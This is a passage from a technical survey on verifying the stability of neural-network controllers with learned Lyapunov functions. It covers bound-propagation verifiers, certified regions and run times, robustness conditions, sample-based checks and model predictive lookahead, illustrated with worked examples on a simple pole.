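in discrete and continuous time respectively. The check involves only functions of the current state, so nobody has to simulate a trajectory.

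An exact undiscounted value function passes because it falls at the rate of the running cost. A learned critic $\hat V$ satisfies the policy evaluation equation only up to some error $e(x)$, so in continuous time

$$\nabla\hat V(x)^\top f_\pi(x) = -q(x) - \pi(x)^\top R\,\pi(x) + e(x).$$

The running cost tends to zero near the target, but the error generally does not, so the critic $\hat V$ may increase there. At the edge of the region, the critic has training data on only one side, and the state may leave the region while $\hat V$ is still decreasing.

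### Training a certificate with the controller

In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. Their loss penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. A solver then searches the whole region for violations, and training resumes with any it finds added to the samples. The usual solver for this kind of work is dReal, which handles nonlinear inequalities over the real numbers.

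*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2019 method had trouble beyond two state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic fault. The controller's output at the target could differ from the input needed to stay there, so the target was not an equilibrium and the proof was unsound. Later designs subtract the network's output at the target to make the equilibrium exact.

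Yang and colleagues use a cheap gradient search to find violations during training, and run a rigorous verifier only afterwards. They also changed the condition. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout a box $\mathcal B$ and then looked for a level set inside it. The new condition requires every state in $\mathcal B$ to satisfy

$$V(x)\ge\rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(f_\pi(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ f_\pi(x)\in\mathcal B\,\big],$$

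where $\kappa>0$ sets a minimum rate of decrease. This certifies the part of the box where $V<\rho$.

Suppose the motor on the one-number pole can push with a force of at most 1, and the policy is $u=-1.5x$ up to that limit. At a tilt of 1, a full push just holds the pole still, and beyond that the pole falls. With $V=x^2$, the older condition fails on the box from $-1.2$ to $1.2$. The new condition holds with $\rho=0.98$ and $\kappa=0.01$, and certifies every tilt up to 0.99. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, Yang and colleagues could always find violations of the older condition but verified the new one.

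### Bound propagation

The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN computes bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove the condition, it splits the box and tries again, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

The pole example shows why splitting is necessary. For tilts between 0.3 and 0.6, the term $2x$ lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and the push between $-0.9$ and $-0.45$. Adding these ranges puts the next tilt between $-0.3$ and 0.75, which does not rule out a rise, although the true next tilt is always half the present one. For tilts between 0.5 and 0.6, the same calculation gives a next tilt of at most 0.45, which proves the decrease. The calculation proves a decrease whenever the upper end of the interval is less than 1.25 times the lower end. About 30 intervals on each side cover the tilts from 0.001 to 2/3, but no finite number of intervals reaches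 zero.

$\alpha,\beta$-CROWN uses linear bounds, which account for how the push depends on the tilt. Nonlinear terms still loosen these bounds. The number of boxes, like the number of points in a grid, can grow exponentially with dimension.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the bounds in the training loss, which makes the networks easier to verify. The method splits difficult boxes during training and passes the resulting boxes to the verifier. The final check still visited about 18,000 subproblems for the cart and pole, 154 million for the six-state quadrotor and 2.7 billion for an eight-state version. The controller in the eight-state version uses a simulated distance sensor, so the proof must also cover errors in the estimated state.

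Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function in *Hyperlyve*. The network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces, so its gradient is constant on each piece and only the plant and its controller remain nonlinear. Their program lists the pieces and checks them in parallel. They also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

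### Certified regions and run times

| Work | Plant | State variables | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor | 6 | volume 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with sensor | 8 | volume $6.7\times10^{-9}$ | 8.9 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | volume 1.35 | 2.7 seconds |
| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor | 6 | volume 54.4 | 49 seconds |
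| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor with sensor | 8 | volume $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.8 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | volume 306 | 21 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | box of $\pm\pi/8$ | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | whole box | 77 seconds |

The times for Yarbrough and colleagues include learning the Lyapunov function, while the other times cover only the final check. For the robot arm, the final check took 143 seconds, and two general verifiers failed to finish it within an hour.

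Volumes can mislead in high dimensions. Shi and colleagues enlarged the region for the eight-state quadrotor 164-fold, which makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Their region for the six-state quadrotor fills about 1% of the box they searched. The boxes in the last two rows are not directly comparable with the volumes, because trajectories may leave a box even if $V$ falls throughout it.

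The ten-state result also does not show that verifiers can handle ten-state robots, because the epidemic model has no network controller and its Lyapunov function has only 107 pieces, compared with 3,010 for the arm. For the six-state quadrotor in continuous time, Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories cannot leave one level set, and the proof took 58 hours.

### The gap around the target

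Most of these checks leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease tends to zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, build networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so only the decrease needs checking. They still exclude a neighbourhood, and they note that this can guarantee practical stability but not convergence to the target.

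The size of the gap around the target varies. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within $10^{-6}$ of the target, while the methods they tested against exclude states within about $10^{-4}$ to 0.1. In one earlier pendulum proof, the gap had a radius of 0.4 in a region of radius 4. *LLM2Cert* (2026) revisits that pendulum and tries to prove full convergence, using language models to propose certificates that a solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies.

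Linearisation can close the gap. If the linear approximation of the controlled plant at the target is stable, the plant converges to the target from some neighbourhood around it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines this test with a dReal proof over a larger region for a magnet that holds up an iron ball. The two proofs together cover the whole region only if the neighbourhood from the linear test includes the gap.

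A certificate also applies only to the model used in the check. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof for that network does not account for how the network differs from a quadrotor.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow for a disturbance of size at most $\epsilon(x)$ that enters the plant through a matrix $G$. Outside a small ball around the target, they require

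$$\nabla V^\top f_\pi + \|G^\top\nabla V\|\,\epsilon(x) \le -\omega(x),$$

where $\omega$ is positive away from the target. The state then ends up near the target and stays there. For example, the plant $\dot x=-x+d$ with $|d|\le0.1$ and $V=x^2/2$ meets the condition whenever $|x|$ exceeds 0.1. The engineer must know a bound on the disturbance but not the disturbance itself.

### Verified neural policy iteration

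*Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the critic as the Lyapunov function. The method starts from a stabilising policy and a known model, and runs continuous-time policy iteration with a neural network as the critic. dReal then checks that the critic's value falls at some minimum rate outside a small neighbourhood of the target.

The check was useful on a pendulum. With 50 hidden units, the value function appeared to converge after five rounds and looked much like the one from a network with 100 units. However, the 50-unit controller did not stabilise the pendulum, while dReal verified the 100-unit controller.

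Meng and colleagues tested two ways of fitting the critic. One fixes the hidden weights at random values and solves for the output weights by least squares. Its running time grows with the square of the number of state variables and the cube of the number of units. On a test problem with four state variables, it needed 3,200 units for an error of 0.001 and 6,400 for 0.00001, so reaching the smaller error takes about eight times as long. The other method trains all the weights by gradient descent. With 800 units, it reached an error of about 0.01 for every number of state variables they tried, but more units or training steps did not reduce the error much.

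Gradient descent could also produce unstable controllers, so Meng and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the policy's slope at the target toward the gain from Kleinman's method. On the cart and pole and two quadrotors, the resulting controllers reached equilibrium in under two seconds, while the costs of PPO and two related methods diverged. Policy iteration had an advantage in this comparison because it used the exact model and a stabilising term that PPO lacked. The result also comes from simulation, which is weaker evidence than the solver's proof for the pendulum.

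### Policies from ordinary deep reinforcement learning

PPO and SAC also produce critics, but these are usually poor stability certificates, since even an exact discounted value function may not decrease along every trajectory. An engineer can instead freeze the policy and train a separate Lyapunov function for it. Yarbrough and colleagues used this approach to certify the robot arm's controller, which has four layers of 64 units. They had trained that controller with a method designed for stability, not with ordinary reinforcement learning.

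The program also listed the 6.4 million linear pieces of an aerospace policy network in under 16 minutes. The network was trained by reinforcement learning and has eight inputs and two layers of 256 units. This run tested speed and did not establish stability.

An ordinary policy may also miss the target slightly. On the one-number pole, $u=-1.5x+0.01$ settles at a tilt of 0.02, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to zero. The engineer can correct the offset or accept a proof of convergence to a neighbourhood of zero. A failed search for a certificate doesn't prove that a policy is unstable. Wei and colleagues note that theorems guarantee that suitable Lyapunov functions exist for stable systems but generally don't show how to find one.

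### A Lyapunov constraint on the actor

Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif, in *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints*, enforce stability while the controller learns. Their scheme dates from 2020 at the latest, because *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (2020) cites it. The engineer must supply the model $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, a stabilising controller, and a Lyapunov function $V$ that falls at a rate of at least $k(x)$ under that controller. The actor then looks for the input that minimises

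$$\hat w^\top\dot\varphi(x) + r(x,u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \le -k(x)+\gamma.$$

The first expression is the running cost $r$ plus the rate of change of the critic $\hat w^\top\varphi(x)$. Here $\gamma$ is a small positive tolerance, not a discount factor. The constraint does not involve the critic, so the plant remains stable even if the critic is badly wrong. The known controller always satisfies the constraint, so at least one input is always permitted.

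According to the theorem, the state converges to the set where $k(x)\le\gamma$. In the case study, $k=0.1\|x\|^2$ and $\gamma=0.01$, so the state ends up within about 0.32 of the target. In general, the constraint allows $V$ to increase inside that set, so it guarantees convergence only to the smallest level set of $V$ that contains the set. The two sets coincide in the case study because both are circles.

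Göhrt and colleagues also prove that the input and the critic's weights come close to their moving optima, but the result for the weights requires persistence of excitation. In simulations of a two-state plant from 2,601 starting states, the method had a lower cost than the known controller for a range of those states. The method cannot reach the optimal policy if that policy would make $V$ rise.

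The online check is a single inequality at the current state, so it scales well with dimension. The hard part is finding $V$ for a large plant. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) applies a related idea to the cart and pole, using the critic as $V$.

### Conditions checked only on samples

Lyapunov-based actor-critic methods can work without a model. They train a critic as a candidate Lyapunov function and penalise the actor when the function's value rises along recorded transitions. The computation grows with the amount of data rather than the number of boxes in the state space, but the guarantee is much weaker.

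If the penalty uses an average, many small decreases in $V$ can offset a few large violations. For example, if $V$ falls by 0.01 in 999 transitions and rises by 5 in one, the average change is still negative, at about $-0.005$. Even if $V$ decreases at every sampled state, a proof needs a bound on how quickly the change in $V$ can vary between samples. Shi and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming such a bound without a practical way to compute it.

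In an experiment by Li and colleagues, every cart-pole and quadrotor controller passed a test on sampled trajectories after only the first stage of training, but a gradient search found violations of the decrease condition in every run. These violations mean that the Lyapunov functions did not prove stability, although the controllers may well have been stable.

Li and colleagues sampled more than a million trajectories of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million states drawn the same way fail. But the gradient search often still found violations, so they had no formal certificate.

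### Lookahead as a Newton step

A controller can also correct a poor value estimate while it runs. With $\ell$-step lookahead, it uses a model to find the next $\ell$ actions that minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} g(x_j,u_j) + \hat V(x_\ell),$$

applies the first action, and repeats the calculation at the next state. This is a form of model predictive control.

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bertsekas explains why lookahead works so well for LQR. The cost of the one-step lookahead policy is the result of a Newton step from $\hat V$ towards the optimum. With $\ell$-step lookahead, $\ell-1$ value iterations precede the Newton step. For a one-state plant, the policy is stabilising for any estimate $\hat V=Kx^2$ with $K\ge0$ if $\ell$ is large enough.

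On the one-number pole, one-step lookahead with the estimate $0.9x^2$ gives a destabilising policy. With two-step lookahead, value iteration first raises the coefficient to 2.89. The resulting policy is stabilising, and its cost is 3% above the optimum.

Lookahead can also restore stability lost to discounting. On the plant $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k+u_k$, the optimal value function for $\gamma=0.5$ is $0.0342x^2$, and its policy is unstable. If the controller uses this function as $\hat V$ but does not discount the costs in the lookahead, it needs at least six lookahead steps to stabilise the plant. With six, the state shrinks by only about 2% per time step.

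Because the controller plans only from its current state, it needs no grid over the state space. The optimisation has $\ell$ times as many variables as the plant has inputs. If the plant is nonlinear, the optimisation may be non-convex, so a solver can return a poor plan. The engineer also may not know in advance how many steps are enough.

A longer lookahead also cannot correct a wrong model. If the model of the one-number pole has the tilt growing by a factor of 1.3 per step instead of 2, a long lookahead gives a gain of about 0.89. With that gain, the real pole's tilt grows by 11% per step.
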